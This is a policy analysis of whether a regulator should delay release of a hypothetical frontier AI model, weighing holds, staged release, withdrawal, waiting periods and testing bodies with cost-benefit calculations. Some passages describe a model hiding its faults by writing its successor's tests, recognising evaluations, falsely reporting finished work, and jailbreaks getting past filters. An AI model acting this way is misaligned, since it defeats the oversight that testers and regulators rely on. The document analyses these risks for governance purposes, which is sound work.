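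Withdrawing a model harms customers who depend on it. In June 2026 Anthropic had to cut off every user of two models because it could not block only the foreign ones. Alder could prepare better by keeping an older model ready to take over and by learning to disable single accounts or functions. It could test both in a drill before release. If the drill overran or left a hospital without a working system, Alder would learn of the weakness before a real withdrawal.

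A power to withdraw models also needs published rules for restoring them. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider "presidential regulation", such as the June restrictions, less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

### Limits on use inside the company

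None of these measures would stop Alder's own engineers from using the model. MacCarthy and Beier point out that the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during research and testing.

Internal deployment matters more as models take over the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. METR's estimate that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before is probably a better guide to the speed of research than the amount of code.

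If Alder's model has a hidden fault, it could pass the fault on to its successor when it writes training code or grades the successor's answers. It might also help write the successor's tests, which would make the fault harder to find. A hold on release could speed up work on the successor, because Alder could use the computers it had reserved for customers to do research. By the end of six months, Alder might have nearly finished a stronger model that nobody outside the company had examined.

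During the hold, the regulator could let Alder's staff use the model only for testing and repairs, on machines with no internet access. It could also require a person to approve any change the model makes to training code. Anthropic recently imposed a milder limit on itself when it delayed the full internal deployment of one model. The public loses little from such limits at first, but they slow research, including safety research if they are too broad.

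They are also easy to evade, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability. Teaching a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice a violation unless they could inspect the company's computing records for jobs that the order did not allow. Johnson reports that Anthropic has let staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company, and evaluators like these could make such checks if they had full access to the records.

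### A waiting period before models help build their successors

In his November essay, Amodei announced a simpler limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that he called the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he said the wait could grow over time.

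He wants Congress to impose a longer wait on all frontier developers, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. The wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control. People would have time to study each model before using it to help build the next.

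Fourteen days is enough to reread test logs or rerun existing simulations, but expert red-teaming would need something closer to the legal proposal.

A wait of 14 or 90 days would set research back by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If, for example, each new model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as the last one, they would make two thirds as much progress while waiting as they would with the new model. A 14-day wait would then set them back by less than five days, and a 90-day wait by 30 days.

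*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then gain humanity only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait, and only 28 days with the slowdown assumed above. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay the destruction, whatever its competitors do. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

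Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers even the 60 to 90 days too short. Common Dreams reports that he told TechCrunch nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Representative Greg Casar wants to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on AI that improves itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

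Other critics worry more about the regulator than about the models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the commentator amuseonx warns that if only a few private assessors qualify under the FRONTIER Act and each appointment takes months, the shortage could act as a ban that nobody voted for.

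These objections apply to some parts of the waiting period more than others. A fixed wait of 60 days gives officials little discretion and needs no assessor's approval to end. Officials would gain real power if they could extend the wait and decide which models are "significantly" more capable. Congress could cap the extensions and define the threshold by published tests. But developers could then improve their models in steps small enough to stay below the threshold, and a series of these upgrades would suggest that the rule was failing. Critics who want a stronger rule have the better argument about the 14 days, which leave too little time to discover much. With 60 to 90 days, the result depends mainly on whether anyone uses the time for testing.

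### Models that anyone can download

Almost all these measures work only if the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run the model on private machines and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can no longer vet users, monitor them or switch the model off. Even if the developer agreed to wait before using the model for research, other companies could use it the same day.

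The same features make open weights valuable. Researchers can study the model directly, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and no government can cut customers off overnight, as happened to users of Fable 5. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed within days of publication, but Anthropic did not. Masnick argues that Anthropic says it opposes a ban while seeking to ban everything that makes open models good.

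Nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights, so the regulator should require stronger evidence of safety before it than before an ordinary release. A developer could stage the release by first offering the model over the internet for some months, with monitoring, and then publishing the weights only if no serious fault appeared.

Alder does not plan to publish its weights, but a thief could. The regulator should therefore check how well Alder protects the weights before relying on filters, monitoring or withdrawal.

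### Matching measures to risks

The ratings below are judgements about a closed model like Alder's. The last column shows whether each measure would still work after the weights became public.

| Measure | Misuse by customers | Unauthorised actions in customers' systems | Unauthorised actions from the developer's systems | Unchecked help in building successors | Works once weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
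| Short renewable hold | Strong while it lasts | Strong while it lasts | None | None | No |
| Staged release | Strong until access leaks or widens | Some, because fewer systems are exposed | None | None | No |
| Blocked functions | Some, but jailbreaks get through | Some, if the developer withholds tools | None | None | No |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Some, after the first attempts | Some | Some, if the duty covers internal use | Little | Only for the developer's own use |
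| Ready withdrawal | Limits repeated harm | Limits repeated harm | None, unless it covers internal use | None, unless it covers internal use | No |
| Limits on internal deployment | None | None | Strong, if inspectors can check | Strong, if inspectors can check | Only for the developer's own use |
| Waiting period of 14 days | None | None | Little | Little | Only for the developer's own use |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | None | None | Little | Some, if testers use the time | Only for developers that the law covers |

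## Weighing the delay in one calculation

A hold on Alder's model is worth ordering if it prevents more harm than it costs the public in lost benefits. The illustrative figures from earlier supply most of the sum. The remaining risk *p* is 1.55%, testers find a share *d*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−0.153*t*) of the remaining faults in *t* months, and waiting costs the public *c* = $1 billion a month. The missing figure is *H*, the average loss to the public from releasing a model that has a serious fault. If Alder repairs every fault that the testers find, or else withholds the model, the net value of a hold of *t* months compared with immediate release is

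*pHd*(*t*) − *ct*

### The best length for a hold

Testing finds less each month, but each month costs the same. The hold should therefore end when another month of testing would prevent less than $1 billion of expected harm. After *t* months, testing prevents expected harm at a rate of 0.153*pH* exp(−0.153*t*) a month. Setting this equal to *c* and solving for *t* gives the best length:

*t* = ln(0.153*pH*/*c*) ÷ 0.153

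If 0.153*pH* is less than *c*, even the first day of testing costs more than it is worth. With Alder's figures, that happens when *H* is below about $420 billion.

| Loss if a faulty model is released (*H*) | Best length of hold | Net value of the best hold | Net value of a six-month hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | No hold | 0 | −$5.1 billion |
| $420 billion | No hold | 0 | −$2.1 billion |
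| $500 billion | 1.1 months | $0.1 billion | −$1.3 billion |
| $1 trillion | 5.7 months | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $2 trillion | 10.2 months | $14.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

Six months is close to the best length for the hold only if *H* is about $1 trillion. If the regulator had to choose between a six-month hold and none, the hold would be worth its cost when *H* was above about $640 billion. That is the total cost, at $6 billion each, of the roughly 107 holds needed to find one serious fault.

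If each death counts as a $10 million loss, $420 billion is equivalent to 42,000 deaths. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts $1 billion in property damage as a catastrophe, but a fault that did only that much harm would not justify delaying Alder's model by a day.

Displacement can change the result in either direction. If *H* is $1 trillion but rivals' models would cause 60% of the same harm anyway, the hold prevents only $400 billion of it, and no hold is worth its cost. If rivals would also supply 60% of the benefits, the cost of waiting falls to $0.4 billion a month and the best length is again 5.7 months, but the net gain falls from $3.3 billion to $1.3 billion. If rivals would supply 60% of the benefits and cause none of the harm, the best length rises to nearly 12 months.

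Good monitoring can remove the case for a hold just as rivals can. If Alder could catch misuse quickly enough to prevent 60% of the harm, *H* would also fall to $400 billion.

### The inputs that decide the answer

Nobody knows the true values of *p*, *H*, *c* or the discovery rate, taken here as 0.153. The table uses values from earlier in the case to show how far the $420 billion threshold moves when one of these four inputs changes.

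| Change | No hold pays if *H* is below |
|---|---|
| Waiting costs $0.4 billion a month | $170 billion |
| Waiting costs $3 billion a month | $1.3 trillion |
| Remaining risk is 0.3% (1% before tests that catch 70% of faulty models) | $2.2 trillion |
| Remaining risk is 14.9% (20% before tests that catch 30%) | $44 billion |
| Testers cannot detect a third of the remaining faults | $630 billion |

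The remaining risk affects the result more than the cost of waiting does, because its plausible values cover a much wider range. The assumption that Alder repairs what testers find has very little effect. Testers have a 0.9% chance of finding anything to repair, so if each repair took seven more weeks, the expected cost would rise by only about $15 million.

*H* is the least certain input. An average loss of hundreds of billions of dollars has to come mostly from rare disasters. Suppose that the only important one is a pandemic costing $20 trillion. If 2% of faulty models led to such a pandemic, *H* would be $400 billion and the regulator should release Alder's model at once. If 5% did, *H* would be $1 trillion and the regulator should hold it for almost six months. No evidence can distinguish 2% from 5%, so the regulator cannot use the formula to decide whether to order the hold. The formula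 does show that an official who orders a six-month hold must believe the share is about 5%.

### Harm that builds up after release

The formula also assumes that nobody can limit the loss *H* after release. That is true of instructions for a pathogen, which nobody can recall, but not of a fault that does a little damage every week. In that case, Alder could release the model while testing continued and switch the model off if the testers found the fault.

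Suppose that a faulty model would do $1 trillion of harm evenly over 24 months, and that testers find faults at the same rate before and after release. A six-month hold would then prevent about $2.5 billion of expected harm, compared with $9.3 billion if the whole loss came at once. The hold would still cost $6 billion, an average of $1 billion a month. A shorter hold would not be worthwhile either, because even the first month would prevent less than $0.7 billion of expected harm. A regulator can therefore justify holding a model that its developer controls only if the harm might come quickly or go unnoticed.

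### Keeping options open

Economists have a general argument for waiting before an irreversible step. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applies it to developing a natural area. People can still develop the area later if they preserve it now, but they cannot undo development. If they could learn more by waiting, an analysis that ignores this will overvalue immediate development. The correction is the *quasi-option value*, the value of the information that a delay makes available.

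Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, calculates the correction for a simple two-period case. To be justified, immediate development must offer an extra benefit at least equal to the chance that preservation will prove better multiplied by how much better it would be, discounted to the present.

For Alder, suppose *H* is $1 trillion and the model would bring the public $1 billion a month for 20 months. Immediate release is worth $20 billion in benefits minus $15.5 billion in expected harm, or $4.5 billion. Never releasing the model is worth nothing, so an analyst who compared only these two choices would recommend release. But testing for six months first is worth $14 billion in benefits minus $6.2 billion in expected harm, or about $7.8 billion. The quasi-option value is the difference between testing first and releasing immediately, about $3.3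 billion.

That difference is the $3.3 billion the formula already gives for a six-month hold. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit if the analyst has properly allowed for learning. An official who did this calculation and then added extra value for keeping options open would count the same benefit twice.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that a delay also gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. It cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Alder's regulator is in a similar position, since the value of waiting depends mainly on *H*.

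The result depends on how long the benefits last. If newer models made Alder's obsolete in six months, releasing it would bring $6 billion in benefits and $15.5 billion in expected harm. The regulator should then refuse to allow its release in its present state at all, unless rivals' models would cause most of the harm anyway. Delay is also partly irreversible, because patients can't recover the six months they lose, and defenders can't recover the time they needed to repair a flaw before an attack.

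The value of a hold also depends on what Alder does with the computing power that customers would have used. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service over an 18-month period of rapid progress. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan assumes these starting risks, and the catastrophe is a loss of control over AI rather than a fault in one product. But the result suggests that a hold reduces risk more if Alder uses the spare computing power for safety research than if it uses it for a successor.

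### Precaution and the burden of proof

Many people think calculations like this one are the wrong way to decide about catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for taking precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He observes that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians may put off a precaution without good reason when it costs money now and its benefits come in the distant future. He also distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot.

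Sunstein's point about expected value is a reason to do the calculation and to include small chances of enormous losses in *H*. Each tenfold increase in *H* adds about 15 months to the best hold. If *H* were $10 trillion, for example, the best hold would be almost 21 months. The politics of delay also matter here, although a hold on Alder costs money immediately and might prevent harm within the year.

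Uncertainty is the more serious difficulty, because nobody can assign a reliable probability to an engineered pandemic. One well-known rule for such cases is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule works poorly for Alder because six months of testing would miss about 40% of the remaining faults, so releasing the model after the hold has the same worst outcome as releasing it now. A regulator who followed the rule strictly would never allow the release of a capable model. But refusing release has a bad worst case too, for example if attackers get a similar model elsewhere before defenders have used Alder's to repair a critical system.

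Calls for precaution are often demands about who bears the burden of proof. Alder cannot prove that its model is safe, because no number of clean trials can prove that, and the regulator cannot prove that the model is dangerous, because the tests found nothing. Whichever side bears the burden will therefore lose, so the MONITOR Act, which makes the developer seek approval, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which requires a finding of imminent danger, could lead to opposite results on the same evidence.

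A fairer rule would require each side to show what it can. Alder has the model, the logs and the staff who ran the tests, so it should have to document what it tested and what it left out. The regulator should have to name the harm it fears, the missing test, and the reason to expect that test to give an answer before the hold ends. If Alder withholds its records, the regulator can reasonably assume a low detection rate. If the regulator cannot name a missing test, the release should go ahead.

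### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists who have modelled the adoption of AI reach opposite conclusions about delay, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. They assume that society learns about this danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have switched. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability. A sector should switch only when its extra output outweighs the expected damage from being unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more sectors should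 switch over time, starting with those that could do the least damage.

In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher. Faster growth justifies more delay because the possible damage grows too, and because a short wait gives up little compared with the large gains to come. The effect reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

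This is a good argument for caution over decades, but it does little to support simply waiting six months. On the example's figures, six months without a disaster lowers the chance of one only from 20% to 19.6%. The model better supports what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which the least dangerous sectors may use the technology freely while the most dangerous ones wait. It is also a reason not to leave the decision to Alder alone, because a company that bears only part of the damage will adopt too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and add that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

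In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harm by using AI. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of noticing this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so it rises from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

Suppose that, in each of two periods, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and also does damage of 4 if AI is harmful. If people couldn't learn from use whether AI is harmful, adoption would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below 25%. If they can learn this in the first period, and stop if they discover harm, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm (ignoring discounting). At 40%, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.6, but the 60% chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period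 makes up for it.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers may find evidence of harm without anyone adopting AI. In the table, an optimist is a regulator who expects AI to do more good than harm even without learning more.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may adopt faster |
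| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

Alder can withdraw its model, but doing so would not necessarily reverse the harm, so its case may not belong in the column for reversible adoption. In that column, even lab learning gives an optimist no reason to wait, because the company can sell the model while researchers continue testing it. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which are more gradual than an epidemic. With a pathogen, damage done in the first period might continue long after Alder has switched the model off.

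How people learn about a harm is a factual question, and the answer can differ between harms. Fisher and Hanemann point out that an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing the forest. Similarly, Alder will learn most about its model's flattery from customers, but it can study the model's help with pathogens in a laboratory.

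Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company may care less than society does about harm, or gain more from success, and it may know more than the regulator. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence arrives. If only a finite number of scales are possible, this cap is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

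A staged release that widens as good evidence arrives is closer to such a limit than a fixed six-month ban is. But the best limit could still be zero at first, and calculating it would require the same guesses about Alder's risks and benefits.

### The case for ordering six months

Supporters of the hold can argue that Alder's tests come from a time of weaker models, so the estimated remaining risk of 1.55% may be far too low for a more capable one. If the risk were 5%, a six-month hold would be worthwhile whenever *H* was above about $200 billion. A 1% chance that a faulty model leads to a $20 trillion pandemic would bring *H* to that level. Supporters can add that nobody who takes such a pandemic seriously can confidently put the chance below 1%.

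They can also explain why the hold should last six months. The two tests most likely to reveal unfamiliar faults, a laboratory study with novices and a new simulation, each need most or all of that time. The simulation would also help evaluators test the models that rivals release later, a benefit the formula leaves out.

Testing the model while customers use it would not be an adequate substitute for delay, because Alder cannot recall instructions that a customer has copied. The six billion dollars that waiting would cost is only about 0.02% of a year's American output, and most of the people who would lose it can go on using good models. Rivals do not yet sell anything that could do the same harm. Alder would keep the profits from an early release while other people bore most of the damage from a disaster, so its confidence in its own tests should not be enough to justify releasing the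 model.

### The case for refusing

Opponents can reply that about 98.4% of models with Alder's record have no serious fault, and that the regulator has no evidence that this one has such a fault. To justify a six-month delay, the average serious fault would have to cost more than $640 billion. That average includes faults like false reports of finished work and unauthorised actions, which would usually do far less damage. Nearly all of *H* therefore has to come from a catastrophe whose probability supporters have chosen rather than measured. The same reasoning would justify delaying later models too, however well their developers had tested them.

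The hold would also give up Alder's main advantage, its control of the model. If the harm would build up over months, continued testing after release protects the public while sacrificing much less. If the harm would come from a few biological or hacking functions, the regulator can restrict those functions without taking a coding assistant or a medical research tool away from everyone else.

A six-month delay could increase the danger by leaving defenders less time and giving an advantage to developers that test or disclose less. Supporters of delay count a possible catastrophe among the risks of release, but count only lost convenience and income as the risks of delay.

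### Where the two cases part

Supporters and opponents of a six-month delay could agree that waiting costs $1 billion a month and still disagree about whether to wait. They differ on whether the worst harm would happen before anyone could stop it, and on whether six months of testing would find the faults that cause it. The case for the delay depends on both being true. If the harm would be fast and irreversible but no test could detect it, the developer has reason to restrict the model for much longer or refuse to release it. If the harm would be slow and tests could detect it, the developer has reason to test after release.

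Supporters and opponents also disagree about how to act on a probability that nobody can measure. Supporters act on the highest value they consider reasonable, while opponents want evidence before they act on the probability at all. More data about Alder would not resolve this disagreement, so lawmakers should settle it in advance when they assign the burden of proof.

The remaining disagreement is about whether safeguards can separate the dangerous functions from the useful ones. Suppose *H* is $1 trillion, and 80% of the expected harm comes from functions that provide only 10% of the public benefit. If filters could block those functions perfectly, the best policy would be to hold them back for about 19 months and release everything else immediately. Real filters let some requests through, so they would have to prevent at least 78% of the harm from the dangerous functions for immediate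 release of the rest to remain the best choice. If they prevented only half of that harm, the regulator should hold the whole model for about three months. A few weeks of red-teaming would give a rough idea of which figure is closer to the filters' actual performance.

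## Writing the order and deciding when it ends

Suppose the regulator decides to delay the release of Alder's model and a statute lets it do so. It must then write an order that Alder can follow, testers can carry out and a judge can review.

### Drafting the order

The regulator should begin with the trigger, the fact that brings a model under the order. "Serious concern" would fit any model. A better trigger for Alder would require both that the model can complete tasks at least twice as long as the longest any model on sale can complete, and that its evaluation left out a test that a model of that ability needs. Other companies could then work out whether their next models would fall under the order.

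The order must also identify the model by more than its name. The regulator can record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. One more round of training would change the hash, so the order should also cover any model that Alder builds from those weights or trains mainly on the original model's outputs. The regulator can exempt models below the trigger to avoid restricting small, harmless ones. The order must list the forbidden uses, with a separate clause for any limits on internal deployment.

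Before each test starts, the regulator should set the question, the testers, the finishing date and the passing result. Alder can search its own logs, but outsiders should attack its safeguards. Elon Musk has proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals have the skill, but they profit from every week that Alder waits, so they could suggest attacks but somebody else should judge the results.

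Outside testers need access to the model with its safeguards on and off, its written reasoning, the logs of earlier tests and reserved computing power. Fladgate describes Amodei's proposal that evaluators should have permanent access to frontier companies. Evaluators already inside Alder could start work on the first day. If there are none, the regulator should appoint an official to settle disputes over access within days.

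Some use can continue during the delay. Alder's staff need the model to test and repair it, and a small staged release would let vetted defenders fix critical software.

Parts of the file have to stay secret, including working jailbreaks, Alder's training methods and the test questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. Scale says it withholds the questions because models learn widely distributed tests and then get misleadingly good scores. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound. A judge can read the secret material in a sealed annex. The regulator should publish the rest, especially the conditions Alder must meet to have the hold lifted. The Commerce Department did not publish its conditions in June.

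An appeal has to be quick, because a ruling in month seven would come too late to help Alder. A judge could have 21 days to decide whether the model meets the trigger and whether the missing tests can finish in time, neither of which requires deciding whether the model is safe.

The regulator should also state that ending a hold does not certify that the model is safe. Otherwise Alder could answer a victim's lawsuit by pointing to the government's tests. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and thezvi, who often criticises him, strongly agrees.

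### Who would run the tests

An American regulator would probably turn to CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute now also runs the center.

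On the illustrative figures, each day Alder waits costs the public about $33 million, more than three times the centre's annual budget. Tripling that budget for a year would pay for itself if it shortened one hold by a day.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the White House plans to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, a move that a White House official attributed to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings that the industry dislikes. If the same people supervise the testers and decide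 on the hold, the testers should send their results to Alder and the regulator on the same day, so that nobody can quietly change them.

Britain has more capacity and is adding to it. Its government promised AISI another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But AISI's tests become obsolete quickly. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. A simulation that testers build during the hold on Alder may also be too easy for the next model.

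AISI also depends on American companies for access, which became a diplomatic problem in September 2026. Anthropic released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute for the first time, according to Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic said this was because only a set of American organisations could use the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House cyber director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). An American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s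 new AI models*).

The US had a reason to want to examine the models first, since a model that finds flaws in American systems is sensitive. But a small agency that insists on going first can delay a larger one. The request reportedly covered models that the companies put on sale on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If so, customers had those models before Britain's testers could examine them with the safeguards off.

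The administration reversed the request in October, after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. He was "very confident" of future access but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Access did continue for at least one important model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says AISI tested a pre-release version of it, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*.

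Alder's regulator should therefore have American and British testers work at the same time, and name a substitute in case either government withdraws. It should confirm that both have staff available before it signs the order.

### Three ways to end a hold

The simplest exit condition is a fixed date. Customers can plan around it, and officials cannot drag the hold out. But Alder could cooperate slowly and wait for the date. The model also goes on sale that day even if the most important test is a week from finishing.

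The regulator could instead require the remaining risk to fall below a set level, such as 0.5%. The hold would then last until testing brought the risk below that level. The table applies both rules to Alder, whose remaining risk starts at 1.6%, and assumes that further testing finds nothing.

| How well testing works | Remaining risk after six months | Time to reach 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed so far | 0.6% | 7.5 months |
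| Testers find faults half as fast | 1.0% | 15 months |
| Testers cannot detect a third of the remaining faults | 0.9% | Never |

If the hold ends on a fixed date, the loss from waiting is known, but the risk at the end depends on how well testing works. If it ends only when the risk meets a set standard, it could last 7.5 months or forever. The regulator would have trouble telling which of the three rows applied, because the tests come back clean in all of them.

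The third option is a fixed date on which the hold lapses unless the regulator shows cause to extend it. To show cause, the regulator should have to name an unfinished test or repair, explain why it is late, and say when it will be finished. General unease would not count. A cap on extensions would limit the total delay. The rule doesn't guarantee any particular level of risk, and it works only if someone outside the agency can reject a weak excuse. It is still the best of the three options for Alder, because a regulator can tell whether a laboratory study has finished much more reliably than whether the remaining risk is 0.4% or 0.6%. Deadlines constrained American drug regulators in a similar way and sped up their reviews.

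### Ceilings, deadlines and an unknown

The economist Li Gan (2026) finds the same trade-off in AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a laboratory that divides a growing stock of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In an example from the AI Futures Project, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are the project's judgements, not estimates from data.

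The danger in any month depends on the current model, the speed of progress and what safety researchers have learned:

monthly hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of operating a model at the current level, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

A regulator promises that the hazard will stay below a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, a monthly chance of just under 5%, and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. It limits the delay to 12 months because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The laboratory therefore needs its safety knowledge, *S*, to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. Even with all its computing power in safety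 research, it can add only 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months the deadline allows.

But nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, 17.2 months becomes more than 30, and no rule can meet both promises. Gan finds a policy that meets them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development uses an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years' services. The paper does not establish whether any policy can meet both promises when productivity is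 between 57% and 69%.

If the regulator fixes the ceiling, the length of the delay varies. One such rule leads to a delay of 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. The regulator can instead fix how the laboratory divides its computing power, which keeps the dates the same but lets the risk vary. For example, a rule that gives 7.7% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety always ends the period at month 30. If safety research achieves nothing, that rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer operating dangerous models.

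*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the companion paper, examines who should give up computing power for safety research. Gan finds that customers should if they will receive more than 63.5% of computing power once the period is over, since slowing capability research would delay that gain. Below that share, the computing power should come from capability research. For the same loss to customers, giving safety research a constant share leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe, compared with 51% if the laboratory uses most of the safety computing power early.

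A regulator can also commit to a constant division before it knows how safety research works. In ten of the 13 versions that Gan tests, committing early raises the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with an informed choice from the same set of rules. When safety work also speeds up capability research, it can raise the risk by as much as 5.9 points.

Both papers are about developing AI, not releasing it. The catastrophe they consider is a loss of control rather than a customer's misuse of a model, and a hold on release would not slow the laboratory's development work. The percentages therefore do not apply to Alder.

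The conflict between the two promises does apply here. To guarantee a remaining risk below 0.5% within six months, the regulator would need testers who find faults at a rate of at least 0.19 a month, compared with the 0.153 assumed for Alder. It could assess testers by planting known faults in copies of the model and counting how many they find. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so a good score would be only weak evidence that the testers are ready, but a bad score would show that they are not. The warning about safety work that also advances capability applies too, because Alder could improve its next model while claiming to repair this one.

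### A sample order for Alder

The terms and numbers below are illustrative.

1. For 180 days, Alder may not offer this model to customers. The same applies to any model derived from it that meets the trigger.
2. The regulator orders the hold because the model is far more capable than any on sale and its evaluation had four gaps. Alder stopped its capability runs after a few hours, let only its own staff attack the safeguards, did not check whether the model recognised tests, and ran no laboratory study with novices.
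3. Alder's staff may use the model only to test it, repair it and look for flaws in other software, on machines with no internet access. From day 30, up to 50 vetted organisations may use it through Alder's servers to repair critical software.
4. Alder must give the evaluators full access by day 7, and each day it is late adds a day to the hold. If the evaluators have not started by day 30 for any other reason, the hold ends.
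5. If a rival begins to sell a similar model, the regulator must run the same tests on it and decide within 21 days whether to continue the hold.
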